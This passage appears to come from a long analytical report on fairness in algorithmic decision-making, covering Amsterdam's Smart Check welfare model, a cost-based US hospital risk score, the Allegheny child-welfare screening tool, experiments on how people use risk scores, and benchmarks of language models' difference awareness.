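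The model looked for incorrect applications of every kind, including honest mistakes, so 3% understates what it might have found. The council's argument is still strong. Few welfare screening tools catch 75% of fraudulent applications while wrongly flagging only 10% of the rest, and at a fraud rate of 3%, even one that did would be wrong in about eight of every ten flags.

The city removed age and several other variables in response to the recipients, but still went ahead with the model. Elected politicians had little more say than the recipients did. According to Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, the city council learned of the project only in March 2023, when officials had been working on it for years.

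De Zwart thought the city had done everything the responsible AI literature recommends in the service of "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He doubts that a government may use data on people's past behaviour to judge what they will do next. In his more modest formal advice of November 2023, he argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. A good pilot could have shown that the model was useful enough, but it could not have answered his deeper objection to judging people this way, which would apply even to a model with no measurable bias. Amnesty International holds a similar view. Van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, reports the organisation's call for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government, and for public bodies to stop using them in the meantime.

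### The builders' reply

When Amsterdam ended the pilot, caseworkers went back to doing the first screening, though the city's own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, says that returning to caseworkers was also a decision, and that it let the city avoid an uncomfortable fact. Much of what de Zwart said about layered, hidden biases applies to caseworkers too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

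Alderman Groot Wassink's stated reason for stopping the project, as Çapkurt reports it, was that the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt, vice-chair of Amsterdam's Personal Data Commission, which had approved the project, objects that nobody ever can, and that the real questions are how much bias is acceptable and how to reduce the unwanted kinds. The city could not rule out bias in its caseworkers with certainty either.

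Bias in Dutch benefit enforcement also extends beyond the models. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*, describes an internal analysis at the UWV, the national agency for employee benefits. According to the analysis, the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The comparison with Smart Check is loose, because a fine comes at the end of an investigation and Smart Check worked at the beginning, but the analysis is still a reason to audit the whole process and not just the software.

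De Koning wanted about 12 more months of testing, which was reasonable given the wrong threshold and the small numbers. But the pilot exposed real applicants to investigations while the team learned. The city had avoided this in its first test, when staff checked the model's flags without consequences for anyone. It could have raised the threshold and repeated that test, though this would have taken some staff time.

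The comparison with caseworkers also assumes that the city will keep screening people as it does now. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process discriminated and said her group had always said so. She and other advocates wanted higher benefits, less paperwork and less distrust. The city has some choice over how much it investigates, since it visited every applicant at home until 2007 and then stopped. A spokesperson replied that national law limits how lenient a municipality can be.

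Both sides have drawn general lessons from a single model, tried for a few months in one city. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of such systems are scarce. One case is enough to refute the idea that following the recommended steps guarantees a fair and useful model. It is much weaker evidence that no such model could work, because a better-calibrated version was never tried.

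De Zwart would rather the city built an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but don't apply for it. The Dutch benefits service already does something similar. Since 2022 it has used a model to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit and offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the service still uses the model despite criticism from the national audit office. The auditors worried that colleagues who look for abuse could also read the advisers' notes on their conversations with parents.

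## Health-care and child-welfare algorithms studied in use

Amsterdam's pilot lasted a few months and had no comparison group, so nobody could say with much confidence what Smart Check had changed. Researchers have had better records on two American systems: a commercial score that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, and a tool that helps a Pennsylvania county decide which reports about children to investigate.

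### A score that predicted cost

Many US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to rank patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

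The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to compute a risk score for the next. Its inputs included diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The developer wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs but trained the algorithm to predict their medical costs. Cost is an attractive proxy because insurers record it for everybody and sick people generally cost more. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score. The score was well calibrated to cost, so an auditor who tested it only against cost would have found almost nothing wrong.

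The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, by an average of $1,801 a year for the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients with the same costs as white patients were therefore sicker. If, to use invented figures, each condition led to $2,000 of spending on a white patient and $1,600 on a Black patient, a perfect prediction of $8,000 would describe a white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. Predicting cost more accurately would not correct this, because the difference is in the costs themselves. In the hospital's records, Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

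All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other causes, including transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, discrimination by doctors, and patients' distrust of doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or white doctor. Patients who saw a Black doctor accepted more preventive care.

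### Before and after the label changed

The paper's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure comes from a simulation rather than a repaired algorithm. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. They used data on how ill each patient turned out to be, which would not be available to a real predictor, and they did not move up sicker white patients who were below the cut-off.

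To test the label itself, they trained three new models in the same way on two thirds of the data and tried them on the rest. Only the outcome to predict differed:

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% of patients | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
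| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the selected patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%. This is the better estimate of what a hospital could achieve by changing the label. The illness label would work less well for an insurer trying to find its most expensive patients, because the group it selects accounts for 12.1% of spending rather than 16.5%. But the programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and the model that predicted avoidable cost also selected far more Black patients than the model that predicted total cost.

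### Doctors' discretion and the developer's reply

On the day the study appeared in print, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the algorithm. Government Technology reported that they asked the company to show that the product, Impact Pro, did not discriminate, or else stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes a statement in which UnitedHealth welcomed the finding that the model was "highly predictive of cost". The company also said that hospitals should use the score alongside other information, especially a doctor's knowledge of the patient.

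The first part of the statement is true and describes the problem fairly. The second part can be checked against the hospital's records. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had filled the same number of places at random within each score level, the figure would have been 18.3%, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. If it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health within each level, the figure would have been 26.9%. Doctors could therefore have corrected the score but mostly didn't, although the records omit some of the practical reasons for enrolling one patient over another.

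The developer was more forthcoming with the researchers. It repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with them on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues described this as a first step in an unpaid collaboration and hoped the developer would include the improvements in a later version.

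These figures come from past records, so they show whom a new score would rank higher but not who would enrol in the programme. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026), which applies an equity audit to the case, notes that enrolment also depends on whether staff can reach patients, speak their language and win their trust. A hospital can see the result only by comparing enrolment with need after it starts using the score.

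### Two readings of the repair

Ruha Benjamin, a scholar of race and technology at Princeton, wrote the commentary *Assessing risk, automating racism* (2019), which *Science* published beside the study. She praised the researchers for finding the mechanism but objected to how they described it. Black patients do not so much "cost less", she wrote, as they are "valued less", and talk of biased algorithms should not draw attention away from the institutions that value them less. She imagined Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman who died of cancer in 1951 after treatment in a segregated hospital ward, being sent home on the basis of a colour-blind risk score that was low because hospitals spent little on patients like her. Benjamin wanted developers to assess how institutions produce risk instead of assessing individuals' risk, so that the public could hold those institutions accountable.

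Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that "label biases are fixable". Their repair kept the same patients, inputs and training process, and changed only the column used as the outcome. It didn't require a new fairness measure or a statistical method for removing the influence of race. They added that producing a good label requires a deep understanding of the field. Kusner and Loftus open *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), a comment in *Nature*, with this case. They want developers to draw a causal diagram of how race, access to care, need and cost affect one another, and they expect that getting it right will take experiments and expert knowledge.

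The critics are right that someone had to know, or suspect, that equally sick people receive unequal care before the error could come to light. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that conventional validity tests would have approved cost as a measure. With this knowledge, though, an engineer could do something useful in a short time, as the reformers argue. She needed context in Dourish's representational sense, a fact about the setting that she could record in a column of data. The case therefore gives little support to the stronger claim that context can't be recorded in advance.

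Benjamin's objection still applies after the label is changed, however, because a new label changes who gets places in one programme but not the $1,801 difference in care. Recorded illness is also a proxy, because doctors can only diagnose patients who come to see them. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits a year than white patients (4.31 against 4.94) and nearly twice as many emergency visits. If some of their conditions went undiagnosed, even the model trained on chronic conditions would underestimate their needs.

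### Later work on labels

Some hospitals may have no better outcome than cost to train a model on. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, showed that they can sometimes do better by giving the model less information. For example, if two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed area, that person probably committed fewer offences, provided the area has little effect on how often people offend. Adding the neighbourhood to a model then improves its forecast of arrests but worsens its forecast of crime. For models that are linear in the extra feature, they proved more generally that leaving it out improves the forecast of the true outcome if, with the other features held fixed, the proxy rises with the feature while the true outcome falls, or the reverse.

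They then trained two models to predict cost on the public version of the hospital data, a synthetic imitation of the original. One model used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out demographics and past spending. At every programme size, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients. Anyone using the method has to make assumptions about how the label came about, since the true outcome is usually missing. The theorem behind the method therefore formalises something close to what the critics ask for.

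Other researchers have tried to automate the search for bad labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method called AEquity on the same example. The method used a sample of 1,024 patients, or 3% of the data, to choose among total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as the label. Such a method could save an auditor time, but someone still has to propose the alternative labels.

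Even a perfect measure of illness may be the wrong basis for deciding who gets extra care, because the sickest patients do not always benefit most from it. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, studied 9,266 high-risk patients in Washington State on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Some clinics kept ranking patients by their risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. Others switched to ranking them by how much care management would probably reduce that risk. Only 20.4% of the patients in the top third were the same under both rankings. The new ranking favoured people with recent diagnoses, refused prescriptions or new problems such as losing access to food.

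Clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months than expected, a drop of about half. The researchers reported similar effects across racial groups, though the estimated reduction was smaller and less certain for Black patients (65 fewer visits) than for white patients (106 fewer).

The size of the drop is a reason for caution. Only 31% of patients had contact with the care team, and the estimated reduction among those patients was 208 visits. If the programme helped only them, the average reduction across all patients would be about 64, not 92. The researchers did not assign the clinics at random, so something else may have differed between them. All but one of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that provided the care and may profit from the algorithm.

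### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, call screeners decide whether to "screen in" a report about a child, which means sending it for investigation. State law gives them discretion over general protective service referrals, which cover problems from poor hygiene to inadequate housing. Reports of physical and sexual abuse go through a separate process that does not use the county's algorithm. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says the algorithm estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years.

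The county introduced the tool in August 2016 and a second version in December 2018. It calculates a score from hundreds of data elements, and screeners see the score alongside the allegation. They can depart from the score, but the highest scores are "defaulted" to an investigation. The county's page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still presents the tool as part of call screening. In a 2022 Associated Press investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center, Erin Dalton, the department's director, defended the tool, saying workers should not have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". The investigation also reported concerns that the tool could entrench racial disparities.

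A court-ordered removal is another proxy label. It depends on how dangerous a home is, but also on whether an investigator visited and what a judge decided. Families who have used public services more may also have longer records for the tool to draw on.

### With and without the screeners

In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and co-authors compared screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. They estimated that the gap between the shares of Black and white children screened in was 20 percentage points for the tool alone and 9 for screeners using it. According to the research group's summary, GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the county adopted the tool in large part to reduce racial bias.

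The county then told the researchers that it used different data and exclusions for its own analysis. Some children had more than one identification number in the old files, and the county had a better way to identify families with open cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the work. The number of children after the tool's introduction fell from 51,750 to 35,697, and the results changed to these:

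| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main finding held. Screeners using the tool produced a much smaller gap than the tool alone would have, so anyone who audited only the score would have fallen into the framing trap. But this comparison is with a policy the county never adopted, that of investigating every child rated high-risk. The gap barely changed from the one in screeners' own decisions before the tool was introduced.

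The simulated policy would also have screened in more children overall, which could exaggerate the gap. By a rough check, the tool would have screened in 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children if it had selected only those in its stricter "mandatory" category. That 11.7-point gap is still larger than the screeners', even though this rule selects far fewer children than they did. The choice of threshold therefore affects how much the tool's gap differs from the screeners', but probably not which gap is larger.

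In the first analysis, the tool alone was correct for 51.0% of children, and screeners using it were correct for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for screeners, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about which was more accurate. They also noted that screeners did not agree with the tool's definition of a correct decision, so the comparison judged them against a goal they were not pursuing. In addition, the county had recalculated the scores in the data to correct a glitch in the first version, so some screeners may have seen a different score from the one in the analysis.

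In a later study, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of workers discussing scores in their cases. Workers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said that it relied too much on old records and certain risk factors and left out context. They seldom changed a decision to match a score, though they did not oppose algorithms on principle. Their objections match the critics' argument, but this doesn't show that the workers were right. A worker can cite missing context to justify a prejudice as easily as an insight.

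### Which comparison matters

Katherine Rittenhouse, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan studied whether racial disparities in Allegheny changed when screeners had the tool, compared with when they decided without it. In a 2023 draft of *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, they reported that the tool reduced disparities in screening, in opening cases and in removing children from home. The *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* published the final article in July 2026.

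Their result is consistent with the finding that the tool alone would have widened the gap. A score can produce a larger racial disparity than its users' own decisions and still help them reduce the disparity in those decisions, for instance by drawing their attention to low-risk Black families they would otherwise have investigated.

The finding is harder to reconcile with the gap of 7.8 points before the tool and 7.1 after it. The method, difference-in-differences, may partly explain the discrepancy. It compares the change in one group with the change over the same period in a group that the policy did not affect. If the racial gap had widened by 3 points among calls the tool did not score, a narrowing of 0.7 points among scored calls would count as a reduction of 3.7. This calculation depends on the assumption that both gaps would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Putnam-Hornstein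 and Vaithianathan also helped to develop the tool, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### What the records can establish

The hospital's records were better suited to their question than the county's. They contained diagnoses and test results for both enrolled and unenrolled patients, and Obermeyer and colleagues checked that the programme itself had not changed those results much. They could therefore train models on other labels and compare them on the same people. In Allegheny, the decision to investigate affects the recorded outcome, a problem that more records of the same kind would not solve. An investigator who visits a home may find grounds for removing a child, while an equally endangered child whom nobody visits stays at home and counts as a correct decision not to investigate.

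Neither set of records shows what would have happened under another policy. Researchers can use the hospital's records to identify patients whom a new label would favour, but not to measure how much healthier the programme would have made them. The county's records can show how often a simulated rule would have sent investigators to Black families, but not what the investigators would have found or how the families would have fared. To learn about these outcomes, researchers need to vary the policy itself, as Sheth and colleagues did without randomisation.

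*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection. Researchers controlled when workers had the tool and studied real cases, which laboratory experiments on risk scores usually can't do. Access to the score reduced the racial gap in investigations among children with low scores. The paper suggests that a low score prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. Wildeman's transcripts make this plausible, since very low scores were among those that workers noticed. The workers in the experiment also said they wanted greater equality, and the paper leaves open whether the effect would hold in an agency with different staff or families.

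## Controlled experiments with people and language models

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose at random who sees a score, so they can compare decisions about the same cases with and without it. These experiments are usually less realistic, since the participants are seldom judges or caseworkers and their decisions don't send anyone to jail.

### The same score for Black and white defendants

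In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green, who later proposed substantive fairness, and the computer scientist Yiling Chen studied whether people respond to a risk score differently depending on the defendant's race. They trained a model on data on 47,141 US felony defendants whom courts had released before trial, so they knew who had later missed a court date or been arrested. The model used age, type of offence and criminal history but not race. It was well calibrated and about as accurate as COMPAS.

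They then recruited 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants, which included race, and estimated each defendant's risk in steps of 10 percentage points. Participants earned more money for more accurate estimates. About half also saw the model's score.

Green and Chen measured the score's influence as (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*), where *r* is the score, *c* is the average estimate of participants who did not see it, and *t* is the average estimate of those who did. If a defendant's risk score is 60%, and participants estimate the risk at 40% on average without seeing the score and 50% after seeing it, the score's influence is 0.5.

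When the score was lower than people's own estimates, its influence was about 0.6 for defendants of both races. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants also went above the score in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Green and Chen call these patterns "disparate interactions".

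The effect on the estimates themselves was small. A score higher than participants' own estimates raised those estimates by an average of 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.076), although it was statistically significant when Green and Chen analysed each prediction separately. The score also reduced false positives, closing about 39% of the gap between the participants' rate and the model's lower one for both races. Even so, participants who saw the score wrongly rated 18.3% of Black defendants as high-risk, compared with 9.0% of white defendants.

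A defendant's race directly affected how much a higher score raised participants' predictions of risk. Race had no significant effect on departures from the score once Green and Chen accounted for other details in the profiles. Participants went above the score for defendants with more arrests and convictions, and Black defendants had more of both on average. The model had already counted arrests and convictions, and hiding a defendant's race would not stop participants from counting them again.

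The participants could not tell when to disregard the model, though courts often justify risk tools by saying that judges can. The more confident they were, the worse their predictions tended to be, and their ratings of the model's accuracy and fairness were unrelated to how it had performed on their 25 defendants.

In a follow-up, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) compared several ways of presenting a score. Some participants saw the score already filled in as their answer, some saw an explanation of it, and some learned the true outcome after each prediction. Others estimated first, then saw the score and could revise their estimate. According to *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), disparate interactions appeared under every presentation and were smallest when people estimated first.

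*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* also reports a new experiment with a system that learned when to offer advice. For Black defendants, its users had a lower false positive rate and a higher false negative rate than the risk algorithm, so they must have rated fewer Black defendants as high-risk than the algorithm did, the reverse of the earlier pattern. The racial gaps in both error rates were also smaller than the algorithm's. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) describes the evidence from Mechanical Turk as mixed, because Dressel and Farid had found that a defendant's race did not affect people's predictions.

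### How a score changes the weight of risk

A judge must weigh a defendant's risk against his liberty, so a better prediction does not necessarily lead to a better decision. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether a risk score changes how people weigh risk as well as how they predict it. Their 2,140 online participants considered either pre-trial detention or government loans for home improvements.

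Asking one person for both a risk estimate and a decision would have drawn attention to risk even without a score. Green and Chen therefore asked a quarter of the participants for estimates and the rest for decisions. They used the average estimate for each case as the risk that decision-makers perceived, with separate averages for people who saw the score and people who did not. Their fitted model gives roughly these results:

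| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, with score | Loan refused, no score | Loan refused, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 22% | 9% | 19% |
| 60% | 70% | 79% | 37% | 62% |

In the detention setting, the score made people more lenient towards defendants whose risk they put below about 42% and harsher towards those they put above it. The overall detention rate fell from 44.5% to 42.1%. It fell less for Black defendants, whose perceived risk was higher on average, so the racial gap grew from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points. In a simulation that isolated the change in how people weighed risk, that change added 1.9 points to the gap.

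The effect on loans was larger. The score cut the average perceived risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, yet participants refused about as many loans as before. In the simulation, refusals would have fallen to 14.9% if people had weighed risk as they did without a score, but were 23.2% because people weighed it differently with one. A government that introduced such a score to increase lending could end up lending no more than before.

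The loans result is also harder to dismiss. People who see the same score probably agree more with one another, so the average estimate is a better guide to what each decision-maker thought. That alone could produce some of the steeper response in the detention setting, but it would not raise loan refusals for low-risk applicants. Participants did not notice the change in themselves, and those who saw a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

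### From online participants to judges

Judges have more experience than online participants and may trust a score less. They also see the defendant's face and name, which could make race more salient. Green and Chen cite a study of Kentucky, which required judges to consider a risk tool starting in 2011. The tool recommended release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back. The study found no effect on racial disparities.

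*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that Lawson and co-authors found little evidence of racially disparate effects and few good studies in the 21 articles they examined. Another review covered 22 observational studies and rated more than half at serious risk of bias.

The best evidence that scores can reduce disparities comes from the field experiment in child protection. *Better Together?* reports that, without the tool, workers were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-median score than another child at similar risk. With the tool, the rates were comparable. The 60-point gap is much larger than the one in Allegheny's records, so its exact size should be treated with caution. The result still contradicts any general claim that scores make their users more biased.

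These experiments confirm that a score alone is not enough to predict how fairly its users will treat people, but they do not establish a general rule about which group will be disadvantaged. To find out, an agency has to test how its own staff use its tool.

### What benefit recipients think

None of these experiments surveyed the people the scores describe. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, led by Mengchen Dong of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Participants imagined applying for a benefit and choosing, for instance, between waiting eight weeks for a human administrator and getting a quicker decision from an AI system with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongly rejecting them.

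About 20% of the US participants received benefits, a share similar to that in the population. In Britain, the researchers recruited equal numbers of people who did and did not receive Universal Credit, a benefit for low-income households. Many participants accepted slightly less accuracy for a shorter wait, but benefit recipients chose the AI system significantly less often than non-recipients.

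Recipients have more to lose from both a wrong rejection and a long wait, so their interests alone do not determine which option they should prefer. Many British participants still preferred a human even when the AI system was equally fast and accurate. Telling people that they could appeal to a human administrator raised trust only slightly, so a right of appeal may not be enough to make such a system acceptable to them, although it can still correct mistakes.

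The researchers also asked participants to answer as a member of the other group would. Non-recipients consistently overestimated how much recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers paid a bonus for accuracy. Recipients estimated non-recipients' views more accurately. The Max Planck Society reports the direction of non-recipients' error but not its size, so it is unclear how badly their estimates would mislead an official who relied on them.

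A representative poll would have a related problem, because about four fifths of its answers would come from people who do not receive benefits. The average can hide recipients' views, so an agency has to ask them separately, as Amsterdam did when it consulted its council of benefit recipients about Smart Check. The surveys are good evidence for this part of the critics' case. They do not show that human caseworkers treat recipients better, since people can prefer a process that is more biased against them. The choices were also hypothetical, and recipients might answer differently if their rent were due in two weeks.

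### Language models that ignore group differences

In 2024 Google apologised after its Gemini model generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Racial variety is a sensible default for pictures of office workers, but it made these pictures historically inaccurate. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, attribute such mistakes to the tendency in fair ML to treat every distinction between groups as bias. They propose testing for difference awareness, a model's ability to treat social groups differently when the situation calls for it.

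In tests in January 2025, Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China, and Anthropic's Claude said US military fitness standards were the same for men and women. Both prompts told the model to avoid stereotypes, so the examples show how models follow that instruction, not how they answer without it.

Wang and colleagues distinguish between descriptive, normative and correlation tests, which researchers often mix up. Descriptive tests use questions about facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. Normative tests use questions about what should happen, such as who should get a loan, and the answers depend on a value that the designers ought to state. A correlation test compares, for example, how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". A difference between the completions is hard to interpret because the test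 leaves open whether they should match today's workforce or a more equal one.

They reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and reported that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. Their list counts two of the 32 twice because those benchmarks contain more than one kind of test, so the figure is 30 of 37 benchmarks, or 32 of 40 components, about four in five either way.

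### Eight benchmarks and two measures

The new suite has eight multiple-choice benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half the questions and treats them alike in the other half.

| Benchmark | What the model must decide | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Which of two countries has a larger share of a religious group | Population data |
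| Occupation | Which group is overrepresented in a job | US labour statistics |
| Law | When US law allows or requires different treatment | Case law, collected by hand |
| Asylum | Which religious group could better claim persecution | A data set on religious minorities |
| Harmful assumptions | Which of two assumptions about people does more harm | The view that assumptions matching a stereotype do more harm |
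| Harmful phrases | Which of two phrases does more harm | The same view, applied to marginalised groups |
| Affirmative action | Whether to make more effort to recruit a group | The view that past discrimination in employment needs correcting |
| Cultural appropriation | Who should wear or be paid to present something from a culture | The view that taking material benefits from a culture's members is harmful |

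The first four are descriptive and the others are normative. Many questions are rewordings of each other. The 2,000 legal questions come from only 132 scenarios, and Wang and colleagues account for this when they calculate their margins of error.

They sort a model's answers into six counts. Take an invented model with these results:

| | Picks group 1 | Picks group 2 | Says there is no difference |
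|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions where group 1 is right | *A* = 600 | *B* = 100 | *C* = 300 |
| 1,000 questions where "no difference" is right | *D* = 150 | *E* = 150 | *F* = 700 |

The difference awareness score, DiffAware, is *A* / (*A* + *B* + *C*), the share of real differences that the model gets right. Here it is 600 / 1,000, or 60%. The contextual awareness score, CtxtAware, is *A* / (*A* + *D* + *E*), which falls when the model reports differences where there are none. Here it is 600 / 900, or about 67%. Random guessing scores a third on both.

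A model needs to do well on both measures. One that always finds a difference and always picks group 1 would have a DiffAware of 100%, but its CtxtAware would be 1,000 / 2,000, or 50%. CtxtAware also leaves out *B*, so if the invented model had picked the wrong group 400 times and never answered "no difference" in the first row, its CtxtAware would still be 67%.

These measures partly address the complaint that fairness formulas treat all groups as interchangeable, because swapping the groups would make right answers wrong.

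### What the models did

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o did best on popular fairness benchmarks, scoring at least 95%, but they seldom scored above 75% on the new measures. Models with better general knowledge scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Instruction training improved both scores in the five models that the researchers could compare before and after it, so the training does not simply teach models to ignore groups.

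They then added instructions that other researchers had written to reduce bias, such as to avoid stereotypes. In three larger models, these instructions lowered DiffAware on nearly every benchmark, most of all on the normative ones. The exception was the asylum benchmark, where the instructions may have led models to choose one group instead of denying asylum to both. Some answers also became factually wrong. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would now say that neither sex was.

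One of the prompts states that using any protected characteristic is illegal, so a model that then refuses to distinguish between groups is following the prompt. The error is in the prompt, which applies a rule written for decisions such as loans to questions where group membership matters. This is an example of the portability trap. Prompts that instead encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware on the normative benchmarks but generally lowered CtxtAware.

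### A missing ability or a shortcut

Low scores could mean that models cannot recognise relevant differences, or that they can but fall back on an easier rule. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation. Psychologists have found that people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models likewise replace "What does fairness require here?" with "Did I treat the groups the same?"

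To discourage this shortcut, they had models first say whether a question called for equal or different treatment, and then answer it. They tested ten models, including recent ones such as Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.6-Luna, on the four normative benchmarks. Averaging their published scores over the ten models gives:

| Benchmark | DiffAware, direct | DiffAware, two steps | All questions right, direct | All questions right, two steps |
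|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 33% | 52% | 29% | 40% |
| Harmful phrases | 24% | 53% | 60% | 72% |
| Affirmative action | 57% | 85% | 55% | 55% |
| Cultural appropriation | 43% | 54% | 65% | 64% |

DiffAware rose on all four benchmarks, but overall accuracy rose only on the two about harm. On affirmative action, the models gained on questions that called for different treatment and lost as much on the others. GPT-5.6-Luna's accuracy, for example, rose from about 77% to 90% on questions where the groups should be treated differently, but fell from about 44% to 14% where they should be treated alike. In the first step, five of the ten models classified every affirmative action question as calling for different treatment. As Zhang and colleagues partly acknowledge, these models had replaced the shortcut of always treating groups alike with that of always treating them differently.

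They also replaced the models' first-step answers with correct or incorrect ones. On affirmative action, the correct answer helped greatly, raising GPT-5.6-Luna to 86% overall. On harmful phrases, the model got 69% right with the correct answer and 68% with the incorrect one, so the improvement on that benchmark can't come mainly from deciding correctly whether the groups differ.

Zhang and colleagues looked in seven of the models for artificial neurons that responded more when the model labelled a question as calling for equal treatment or for different treatment. Switching off these neurons reduced accuracy by 14 to 20 points on average, while switching off the same number at random made little difference. In six of the seven models, activity leaned towards equal treatment on more than 70% of questions. This is decent evidence that models represent both ideas and tend to favour equal treatment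 by default.

But the experiment limited each answer to a single token, a word or part of one. The models could not reason before answering, which would make them more likely to use any shortcut they had. The experiment is better evidence that prompts can change a model's default than that the model can determine when to depart from it.

### Who decides what the right answer is

Anyone who writes a benchmark has to fix the right answers in advance. For the descriptive half of the suite, this mostly means checking sources, although the legal answers reflect US law only up to the end of 2024. The normative answers depend on values that many people reject. In one question, a conference must choose which of two equally experienced candidates to pay to speak about the religious side of yoga, and the right answer is the Hindu rather than the Christian. Someone who thinks that nobody should win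 paid work because of religion would mark the answers to this question differently.

Wang and colleagues state the value behind each normative benchmark, let users choose which ones to apply, and advise against averaging the scores. A high score on the affirmative action questions means that a model's answers match their position. A company that holds the opposite position can use the same questions to check that its model's answers do not match it.

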